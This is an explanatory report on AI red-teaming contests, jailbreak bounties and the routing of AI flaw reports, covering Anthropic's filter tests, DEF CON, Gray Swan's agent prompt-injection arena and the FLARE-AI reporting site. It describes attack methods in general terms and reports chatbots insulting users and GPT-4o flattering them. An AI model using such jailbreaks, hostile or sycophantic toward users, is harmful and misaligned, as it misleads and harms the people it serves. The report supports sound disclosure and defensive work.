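If the demonstration had lasted five days, Anthropic could have reported a second test in which nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later worked out that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run again with better settings. Most of the affected participants had resubmitted. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. Few other organisers can check for false negatives as easily as Anthropic, which could rerun its grader on stored answers.

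Automatic graders are hard to avoid at this scale. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that human evaluators are difficult to recruit and impossible to involve at every step. Others found it hard to judge how much real-world harm a jailbreak could do, or whether an input that works only some of the time should count. A checklist doesn't help with either judgment, since it measures how closely an answer resembles a dangerous one.

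### An invited group and an open crowd

Participants in the open demonstration found a universal jailbreak and the invited group did not, but they may not have been better at jailbreaking. The two groups attacked different versions of the filters and asked different questions. The demonstration participants needed eight answers instead of ten and could use the grader repeatedly, while the invited group had one resubmission per report. They also spent less time each, about 11 hours compared with roughly 26 for the active members of the invited group.

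Chance could also explain the difference. One entry in 339 contained a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 invited participants had the same chance of finding one, the group would have found none about 58% of the time. A few thousand hours without a success therefore cannot show that a filter would block every universal jailbreak tried in a few thousand more.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, was disappointed that the invited test asked for a single universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2025) wrote that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

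Anthropic did pay for partial successes. Its payments rose with the number of questions answered and totaled $95,000, although nobody answered all ten. But it left partial successes out of its headline result because it was mainly worried about people without scientific training, who would need detailed, correct answers at nearly every step of a long process. Purely as an illustration, Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, since a technique that works on one question may well work on a similar one.

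Their results also support Willison. Even the most resistant of the ten questions had four reports that passed at the half-detail standard, and the easiest had more than 30. No single report covered all ten questions, but someone who collected the reports could have got a passing answer to each one. The grading was generous, which weakens this point but does not refute it. In the public demonstration, two of the four successful entries used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

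### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic kept testing the filters through HackerOne and then redesigned them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions. The main change was to judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it, rather than on its own. Later versions also run a check that uses little compute on every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more.

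Cunningham and colleagues also adopted a measure that gives partial successes more weight. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions. The older filters had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and four of them got answers to all eight questions. The final version of the filters had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and participants found no universal jailbreak. In a trial, it refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

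The new filters are probably harder to break, but the final test was short. If the final version had been no better than the old one, participants would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Bounties can also miss jailbreaks that experts find elsewhere. In the bounty on an intermediate version, no participant found one jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

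### DEF CON in 2023 and 2024

The organisers of the 2023 contest at DEF CON wanted to let as many people as possible test AI models. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran it with models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each participant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, and that seven judges scored the results.

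The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Judges accepted 2,702 submissions, which is 42.3%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%. The rate is high partly because the organisers had already defined what would count as a failure, and some tasks only required getting a model to give a wrong sum. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%.

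Letting people choose their own tasks left some harms barely tested. Participants started 2,350 conversations about getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, but only 191 about whether a model treats minority and majority groups inconsistently.

According to KQED, the participating companies said they would use the data to make their systems safer and that some of it would become public early the next year. The best-documented result is a collection of the conversations for researchers, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* calls the largest semi-public dataset of its type.

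The 2024 contest, which targeted OLMo, was smaller and harder. The judges paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues explain that the judges asked whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted OLMo's documentation. Participants mostly attacked the content filter. While reading their reports, the judges discovered that the event was using a more permissive version of the filter than they had expected.

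The policy researcher whose report led the developers to rule out legal advice described competing in the contest in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The researcher's first report was an ordinary jailbreak. After talking to an organiser, the researcher realised that the real target was the documentation, then tested OLMo's legal advice and submitted eight examples with statistics on how often each one worked. A judge replied that the report was promising but needed 20 examples. The researcher added 12 and won the prize for the best single submission.

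On the second day, the judges also began to require reports in English because they had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. This saved them time but made it harder to report failures that occur only in other languages. The 2023 contest had included a task about such failures.

### Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a website where people compete to break AI systems. One of its contests, in March and April 2025, covered 22 models working as agents with simulated tools, for example as a shopping assistant or a system with access to medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Automated graders judged each attempt first, and participants could appeal to human experts from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

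Attackers succeeded in 12.7% of sessions overall, each of which could contain many attempts. The rate was 27.1% when they planted instructions in material the agent would read, and 5.7% when they wrote to it directly. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. The $171,800 prize fund rewarded speed and the number of successes as well as being first, so the 62,000 successes are unlikely to represent that many different flaws.

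The organisers applied a stricter grader, selected up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, and kept 4,700 attacks as a permanent test. They tried these on 19 models, including two not in the contest. Most models broke the rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. The organisers planned to keep the ranking private to prevent developers from training their models to pass the test and attackers from copying from it.

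A later contest dealt only with planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 464 participants, 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 (about 13%) succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, because a famous or first-listed model might otherwise have attracted more attacks. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, so the results may not reflect normal use.

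Gray Swan has since made this a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a new three-week public bounty on planted instructions, sponsored by several leading laboratories, and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its type so far.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar tests on dangerous biology, but in private. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different jailbreaks. The second prize partly meets Willison's objection. OpenAI invited known specialists, and others had to apply with a short plan.

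OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) opened a second round in September 2025. The third round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), reduced the challenge to five questions and kept the $25,000 prize, but left awards for partial success to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI then replaced these rounds with its permanent programme, which pays twice as much.

These announcements give rules and rewards but no results. Participants cannot publish results either, because the 2025 and April 2026 terms put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the higher reward means few people succeeded, the model became more dangerous, or OpenAI wanted more applicants.

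| Event | Participants | Attempts | Judged valid | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 42% of 6,384 submissions | A dataset for researchers |
| DEF CON, 2024 | 495 | 200 reports | Most failed the first check | New limits in OLMo's documentation |
| Anthropic's invited test, 2024 | 183 active | 113 reports | No universal jailbreak | Payments for partial success and further tests |
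| Anthropic's demonstration, 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | 4 entries, 1 of them universal | Further tests, and redesigned filters by 2026 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 3.4% of attempts | A private test of 4,700 attacks |
| Gray Swan's later contest | 464 | 271,588 chats | 13% of 67,634 submissions | Data on 13 models |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | A permanent programme |

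The shares in the table depend mostly on what the organisers asked for. DEF CON's judges accepted a much larger share of submissions in 2023 than in 2024 because a single wrong answer was sufficient in 2023 but seldom was in 2024.

### Amateurs and professionals

Organisers rarely publish what successful participants do for a living. Anthropic asked its applicants in 2024 whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those it invited had some experience, and a sizeable minority hunted bugs full time, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how many successes came from each group. The DEF CON slides list the 2023 winners only by username.

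The two best-documented winners, both from DEF CON in 2024, were a security engineer and a policy researcher who had tested neural networks before. They were outsiders to the Allen Institute but not really amateurs. Each did well after learning from the judges what a good report needed, which suggests that feedback can make up for some lack of experience.

Professionals have advantages that a contest seldom gives to an amateur. In 2025 the UK AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards for several months, using what it knew about their design. OpenAI says the two teams met about once a week. After each attack, OpenAI strengthened the system and the AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built special versions for the testers. Anthropic told its invited participants how its filters were arranged, but they had one resubmission per report instead of months of discussion. These cases, and the success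 of experts in breaking Anthropic's intermediate version, suggest that people with time, tools and access tend to find the hardest flaws.

### Sharing jailbreaks for fun

Many people who break models never enter a contest. In interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), participants said they did it out of curiosity, for fun or because they were worried about what models could do. Some treated it as a game with a known goal, and one challenged friends and family to play. Many also mentioned social credit. One participant recalled that about 100,000 people had seen a post about getting ChatGPT to rewrite a pop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. That trick was harmless, but people who post ways around safeguards can get the same attention.

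Jailbreaks can circulate for a long time. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected them from several online sources and grouped them into families of similar texts, which it calls communities. One family appeared over 202 days, from February to September 2023. Jailbreaks in the "Advanced" family averaged 934 tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than twice the average for the "Basic" family. But later families were not necessarily more effective, so a growing collection does not show that the people sharing jailbreaks are becoming more skilled.

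Developers use these public collections. Anthropic gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new ones as training examples for its filters. The successful reports in the invited test did not include some well-known techniques, such as "God-Mode", which Sharma and colleagues credit to a jailbreaker known as Pliny. These techniques still worked on models without the filters. Publishing them had helped Anthropic prepare, but had also made them available to anyone who wanted to use them on a less protected model.

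Anthropic accepts reports of biological jailbreaks seen on public sites, so it can also learn about techniques from people who follow these communities but could not break a model themselves.

Companies can also watch their own traffic. Anthropic says that outside the demonstration it could find and investigate users who repeatedly set off its filters, and update the filters. A hobbyist experimenting from an ordinary account might look much like an attacker, so McGregor and colleagues want a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. But on a commercial platform, they would have barred the DEF CON participants whose arguments did not match their data.

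Some companies keep working with successful outsiders. Anthropic started its May 2025 bounty with people from the 2024 test, gave them early access to unreleased filters and then moved them to the next programme. The company gets experienced testers whose reports it can trust more quickly, but newcomers have to compete with them for its attention.

### Posting at once or reporting privately

Posting a jailbreak publicly gives immediate warning to users and to companies that build products on the model. It also lets other people check the claim and prevents the developer from quietly ignoring it. Public examples teach newcomers what a good report looks like. Many DEF CON participants did not know what the judges would accept, and McGregor and colleagues suggest showing successful reports during an event. They also suggest eventually recording flaws in a public database, as security researchers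 do with software vulnerabilities.

Publishing a jailbreak that produces detailed instructions for a weapon carries a much greater risk of helping attackers than publishing one that makes a chatbot swear, so the case for reporting privately is strongest when the subject is dangerous.

Jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that attacks that broke the more robust models tended to break weaker ones too. Publishing such an attack exposes companies that have had no chance to prepare, but reporting it to only one company leaves the others unaware of it. A contest sponsored by several developers could warn them all at the same time if its organisers share the attacks.

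People who want recognition also have to give it up when they report privately. Anthropic gave participants in its demonstration some recognition by naming the winners and describing in general terms what had worked, without publishing their jailbreaks. OpenAI's agreement covers even the communications between the company and the finder, so OpenAI has to rely more on money.

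## How reports get lost, and proposals for routing them

A report of a flaw helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. The clearest documented failure involved Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft tested in India before launching Bing Chat.

### The complaint about Sydney

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney was rude. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Sydney turned hostile after the user compared it to a robot named Sofia. When the user mentioned reporting it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply in which Sydney rejected the user's feedback and called itself "perfect and superior".

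A support agent answered, "I'm not quite sure I understand your post," and asked whether it was about the Bing search engine. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, adds that another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, cites another complaint from 5 December.

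Microsoft launched Bing Chat in early February 2023, about 11 weeks after the first post. By mid-month, users were publishing similar exchanges. In the most famous one, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. On 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". The next day Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, drew attention to the forum thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

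Microsoft said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. It added that these tests helped inform the new Bing. This fits Parakhin's tweet only if the team collected feedback some other way and did not read the forum.

Mollman could not independently confirm that Sydney's replies were genuine, though they closely resemble what Roose and others saw. Microsoft did not comment when Mollman asked about the exchange, so it is unclear whether the agent ever passed the complaint to the team that built the chatbot. It is also unclear how much the model in the Indian test had in common with the one Microsoft launched. The original forum no longer exists, but Willison links to an archived copy.

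The post reached Microsoft, but the agent who read it did not know what Sydney was, and so could not estimate *p* or *V* in the review inequality. A list of products under test, with someone to contact about each, would probably have been enough to get the complaint to the right team.

The right team could also have done something about it. After the February reports, Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and limited the length of chats. Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". If so, complaints from users in the test markets were the company's best chance of finding them before the launch.

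### Unanswered, misunderstood or outweighed

Some reports get no reply. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of ordinary web services that leaked users' data, lists 132 domains whose operators never responded and 27 whose operators the researchers could not reach. One provider said that scam bug reports had overwhelmed it and that it had mistaken the researchers' email for another. The researchers had sent detailed steps for reproducing each problem, along with a video or data. Another service offered an encryption key for confidential reports, but the key had expired almost three years earlier.

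A report about an AI model also went largely unanswered in October 2025. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, had found a universal jailbreak in an xAI model. xAI's bug bounty excludes problems with models and refers people to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent that address screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

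Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove the company was negligent. This is plausible, but people outside the company couldn't tell whether it was silent for this reason or because its mailbox was overloaded.

Other reports reach the right people, who then do little. In 2021 security researchers at Cambridge reported two related flaws involving deceptive text characters. One misled systems that process language. The other made program code look different to a human reviewer than to a compiler. Before publishing, the team told four suppliers of language systems and nineteen suppliers of programming tools. Their post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, describes the result as a large natural experiment.

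Most of the affected programming teams took action, though some needed prodding. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, reports that the 99-day process led to patches for dozens of products. Of the four language suppliers, only Google had acted by the time the researchers presented the flaws in a 2022 talk. Microsoft started on a fix later.

The same researchers reported both flaws, so the quality of their reports probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that data scientists may have a different culture from programmers, that changing and testing a large model costs more, and that the press took less interest in attacks on machine learning. Four suppliers are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

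AI companies have since become more responsive, but not uniformly. In June 2025, *Whisper Leak* (2025) notified 28 LLM providers of a flaw that could let a model reveal information indirectly. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had added defences. Other providers declined to, and several never answered despite repeated messages. xAI fixed this conventional security flaw within about two months, but no person replied to Barton-Cooper's report on its model's answers.

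A quick reply does not guarantee a fix either. On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI safety company, privately told OpenAI about what is now called prompt injection. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and on 19 May suggested ways to reduce the risk, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble published this account on 22 September, after others had found the problem and discussed it widely.

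Preamble, which reported the flaw, says in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that it was still there months later because GPT-3 had no quick fix for it. If its account is right, OpenAI did not lose the report. But the process was private, so for more than four months Preamble's warning did not reach developers with products built on GPT-3, who could have limited what those products did with untrusted text.

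OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company discounted a warning from its own staff. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

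The trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI also used such ratings to judge the trial, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It has since promised to block launches based on qualitative warnings, even when the metrics look good. It also plans to let interested users try some models before launch, so outsiders could raise such concerns earlier.

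The testers were experienced employees whose job was to notice such things. An outsider with the same vague unease, no numbers and no access to the launch team would have had even less influence.

| Report | Where it stopped | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak sent to xAI, 2025 | No sign that a person read it | A way to follow a report's progress |
| Sydney complaint, 2022 | The support agent did not recognise the product | A list of test products and contacts |
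| Deceptive characters, 2021 | Three of four language suppliers did not act at first | Pressure from customers or the press |
| Prompt injection, 2022 | OpenAI had no quick fix | An early warning to other developers |
| Unease about GPT-4o, 2025 | Good test results outweighed it | A rule that expert unease can delay a launch |

### The 2025 proposal for coordinated reporting

In March 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy proposed a new system for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and Appel (2025), who helped write the proposal, explain it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They focus mainly on outsiders who test AI systems.

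Their main argument is that flaws often transfer between similar systems, so an outsider may have to warn several companies. The Cambridge team found that telling them all is slow. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) reports that some suppliers wanted a form on their own website, others used a bounty platform or preferred email, and one group of operating-system maintainers used an encrypted mailing list.

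The plan starts with a standard report, in which the reporter identifies the system and the time of the event, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. Tags on the report help the recipient decide what to fix first. For a flaw in a model's answers, the reporter should also measure how often the bad answers appear for relevant prompts, which is the same kind of evidence the DEF CON judges wanted.

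The paper also proposes that AI companies run a dedicated reporting programme instead of just publishing an email address. Under this proposal, reporters could stay anonymous and still talk to the company while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. The programme's rules would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and would protect people who follow them. Such a programme might have prevented the silence after Barton-Cooper's email, because reporters could see whether the company was working on their reports.

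The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, triage them and send them to everyone affected. That could include the model's developer, the companies that host it or build apps on it, and government agencies. The public would find out after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

Computer security already has organizations like this. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped vendors coordinate fixes since 1988. A center for AI would be particularly useful when nobody outside a company knows which model its product uses. A person who finds a flaw in a shopping assistant may not be able to find out who developed the model, but the center could ask the shop.

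In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre complains that people either email the developer about a flaw and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company, and that neither method ensures a fix. The proposed center would make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a report, since other people would know about it. But the proposal gives the center no power to make a company act.

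### What the designers of FLARE-AI found

FLARE-AI, which several of the same people released on 1 July 2026, puts part of the proposal into practice. It is a free, open-source website where anyone can write one report about any general-purpose AI system and send it to several organisations. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people. Nine experts worked at AI developers and three at bug bounty platforms.

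The first of five problems Longpre and colleagues identified is that people do not know where to report. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and even fewer knew of CERT/CC. People were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous and what would happen to their reports. The three systems that accept anonymous reports are Anthropic's vulnerability form and the forms run by CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database.

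The rules on what each system accepts are also hard to interpret, and organisations sort harms into incompatible categories. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme, and directs reports about the fourth elsewhere.

The third problem is that even the longest form, with 53 fields, leaves out information recipients need. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they had to know whether a flaw was already public, or soon would be, to decide how urgent it was. Of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about this.

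Recipients also rarely share reports with each other. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors. A reporter who wants to warn a dozen companies may need a day or more to fill in all their forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

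The last problem involves material that is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a user who saves one as evidence or attaches it to a report may be committing a crime. Only the AI Incident Database's form gave any guidance about this.

### One report's route through FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues show how a report passes through the form's eight steps, using a sample report about someone who copied some of the internal parameters of OpenAI's models through their public interface.

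The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question would end the process, and the reporter would see instructions for contacting the proper authorities. In the sample, the reporter answers yes to the first two questions and no to the last.

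The answers about harm and bad intentions sort reports into four types (real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards) and determine which questions appear later. The sample flaw could help an attacker, so the reporter has to say what access an attacker would need. Someone reporting that a chatbot gives bad medical advice would not see that question.

The reporter then identifies the system and describes the harm. The sample report names GPT-3.5-Turbo and describes a privacy problem that affects developers and organisations, rated as severe but uncommon. The website shows the chosen product's terms and policies, and the reporter explains which ones the flaw may violate. Next, the reporter provides the evidence, the steps for reproducing the flaw and any plans to publish. The sample reporter intends to publish within 30 days.

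In the final step, the website produces a file that software can read and suggests recipients based on the earlier answers. The reporter can add or remove recipients, or download the file and send it directly. The sample report is addressed to OpenAI and a general database of AI flaws. The file can be converted into the formats that different recipients use, so a company could feed it into its existing system without anyone retyping it.

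FLARE-AI does not keep reports by default. This protects reporters and avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal. But it also means there is no central record of how often people reported the same problem or how long the company took to respond.

The sample also has weaknesses a reviewer would have to resolve. The reporter states that harm has already occurred, but the report describes a test by an independent observer and mentions no victims and no harm other than the loss of confidential information. The report also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, while its detailed results come from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Reports from the public will need more follow-up questions than this sample, which was written by the designers of the reporting system.

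The designers knew the question about harm was difficult. In an early version, reporters had to say whether they were describing a "real-world" incident. Vulnerability coordinators found this ambiguous, so the designers changed the wording to ask whether harm had already occurred.

### Few questions or many

Reporters prefer short forms but recipients prefer long ones, and the two preferences are hard to reconcile. If a form doesn't ask for the model version, a reviewer has to write back to get it, and the answer may take days or never come.

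The experts' requests show how quickly a form can grow, even when each request is reasonable. Developers wanted to know the reporter's country, because some laws apply only in certain places, and they wanted a reliable way to find the conversation in their logs. Child safety experts wanted more warnings. Security coordinators wanted standard vulnerability categories and a question about whether the reporter had already told anyone else.

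Reporters objected that they could not answer some of the questions. One section asked what had caused the flaw, such as the training data or the developer's hidden instructions, which outsiders usually can't see. A made-up answer is worse than a blank one because it can mislead a reviewer. The designers added an "unknown" option for the affected model after noticing that people who did not know which model they had used would otherwise pick the wrong one.

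FLARE-AI's final form has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 4 required fields, Anthropic's has 5, and the one from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has at least 18. FLARE-AI saves a lot of time for someone who would otherwise have to complete several forms, but little for someone reporting to one company.

The same convenience could create work for recipients. If 100 people each send one flaw report to ten companies instead of one, and each report takes 10 minutes to skim, the companies will spend about 167 hours skimming instead of 17. Many of the reports will be irrelevant to some recipients. Security researchers also warned the designers that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning rather than exact wording.

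A Disclosure Coordination Center could avoid much of this by skimming each report once and forwarding only the promising ones. It would need the same 17 hours, but its mistakes would do more damage. In the earlier hypothetical, reviewers who skimmed submissions kept three valuable ones out of four. A center that did no better would keep a quarter of the valuable reports from every company. Ten companies that skimmed separately would rarely all miss the same report, unless they shared a blind spot. A center could therefore save a lot of time by filtering reports of minor flaws, but it should probably forward anything that might be severe, even if it looks doubtful.

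### Who has agreed to use it

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face, MITRE, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database helped to develop FLARE-AI, and Longpre and colleagues report that several organisations committed to connecting to it. A company that helped with the design will not necessarily act on the reports it receives. At the release, Zhu and colleagues described the website as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, which they did not name. For other organisations, the website gave reporters a file and a list of suggested recipients.

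A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that FLARE-AI sent reports into CERT/CC's coordination process, and warned that the system's success depended on AI companies choosing to take part. Longpre and colleagues have tested FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used early versions to report flaws they had already found. They have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or gets flaws fixed sooner.

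FLARE-AI could help most with reports that would otherwise reach nobody, or only one of the affected companies. It might also have helped with the Sydney complaint if the user had known about it, because a developer would have received the exchange in a standard format. But the user complained where a Microsoft customer naturally would. A separate website will miss many such users unless companies link to it from their products or train support staff to use it.

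Companies can also collect reports inside their products, but a feedback button is a poor substitute for a reporting form. Google does not consider a disclosure programme the right solution for jailbreaks and relies partly on a thumbs-down button beside each answer. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button, they could label an answer as unsafe but could not explain a method that worked on many questions, and they received no acknowledgement.

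Better routing helps less when a company understands a report but decides not to act on it. The *Whisper Leak* researchers contacted every provider directly, and some still refused to make changes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse that would both grade and forward reports. It would notify the affected companies and governments at the same time, allow limited time for fixes, and then help the finder publish. Participating laboratories would pay for rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each company took to fix problems.

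They argue that companies have an incentive to play down jailbreaks because they advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. These contacts give Gleave much more leverage than an amateur has, but Gleave has still found that laboratories dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them.

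The clearinghouse would hold detailed descriptions of dangerous jailbreaks, so it would need very good security. It would also need a common standard for severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their standards in enough detail for an expert to tell whether a finding qualifies. Publishing them is easier for cyberattacks than for biology, where Anthropic has good reason to keep its rubric private. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have helped produce a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

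Anthropic has also opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders are not paid, but they can warn other affected companies, and they can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The channel is much more open than Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. The subject may matter too, since a company can often fix a software weakness that an AI helps someone find, but has no similar fix for instructions for making a weapon.

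### What testers risk

Outsiders worry that filing a report could look like admitting they did something wrong. An early version of FLARE-AI had a field for "policy violations", meaning rules that the AI system had broken. Some of the experts thought it looked like such an admission, so the designers renamed it "potential policy violations".

The worry is reasonable, because a tester usually has to ask a model for dangerous answers to show that it will give them, and asking may break the company's terms of use. The company can then close the tester's account or sue. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that the terms of leading generative AI companies effectively prohibit outside safety research, including tests of whether jailbroken models threaten national security. Some terms also ban reverse engineering, or the automated data collection that a tester may need to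 measure how often a model fails. The statistical evidence that reviewers want can therefore be riskier to gather than a single example.

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Longpre and Appel later suggested that a company promise not to take legal action against a tester unless it had evidence that the tester had broken its published rules for research. Testers would not have to prove their good intentions. The wider proposal also covers account bans, which most hobbyists are more likely to face than a lawsuit.

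In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop bringing charges under the main federal hacking law against people doing security research in good faith. But this policy may not cover all AI research, as HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, explains in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, someone who gets a chatbot to express a racial bias has found a flaw, but prosecutors may not consider that security research.

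HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The company also grants researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports them if someone else pursues them over authorised work. Companies can show adoption with a banner on their HackerOne page. In the announcement, HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers but did not name any company that had adopted the protections.

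Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree on the timing. They must test only to find a reportable vulnerability, and do no more than they reasonably need to prove it exists. That limit works for a website bug, which one successful attempt can prove, but it is harder to apply to a model, because a reviewer may want to see 20 attempts and a cautious tester may stop after one.

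OpenAI selects a network of outside testers through applications and commissions their work, which may be as little as 5 to 10 hours a year for some of them. The testers have permission for this work, but the arrangement does not help someone who finds a problem without an invitation.

HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, but many AI products combine one company's model with another's software. If a tester examines a shop's AI assistant, the shop's promise does not prevent the model's developer from closing the tester's account or making a legal claim. The shop would support the tester against such a claim, but the tester would still have to deal with it. A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors or make it legal to possess child sexual abuse images.

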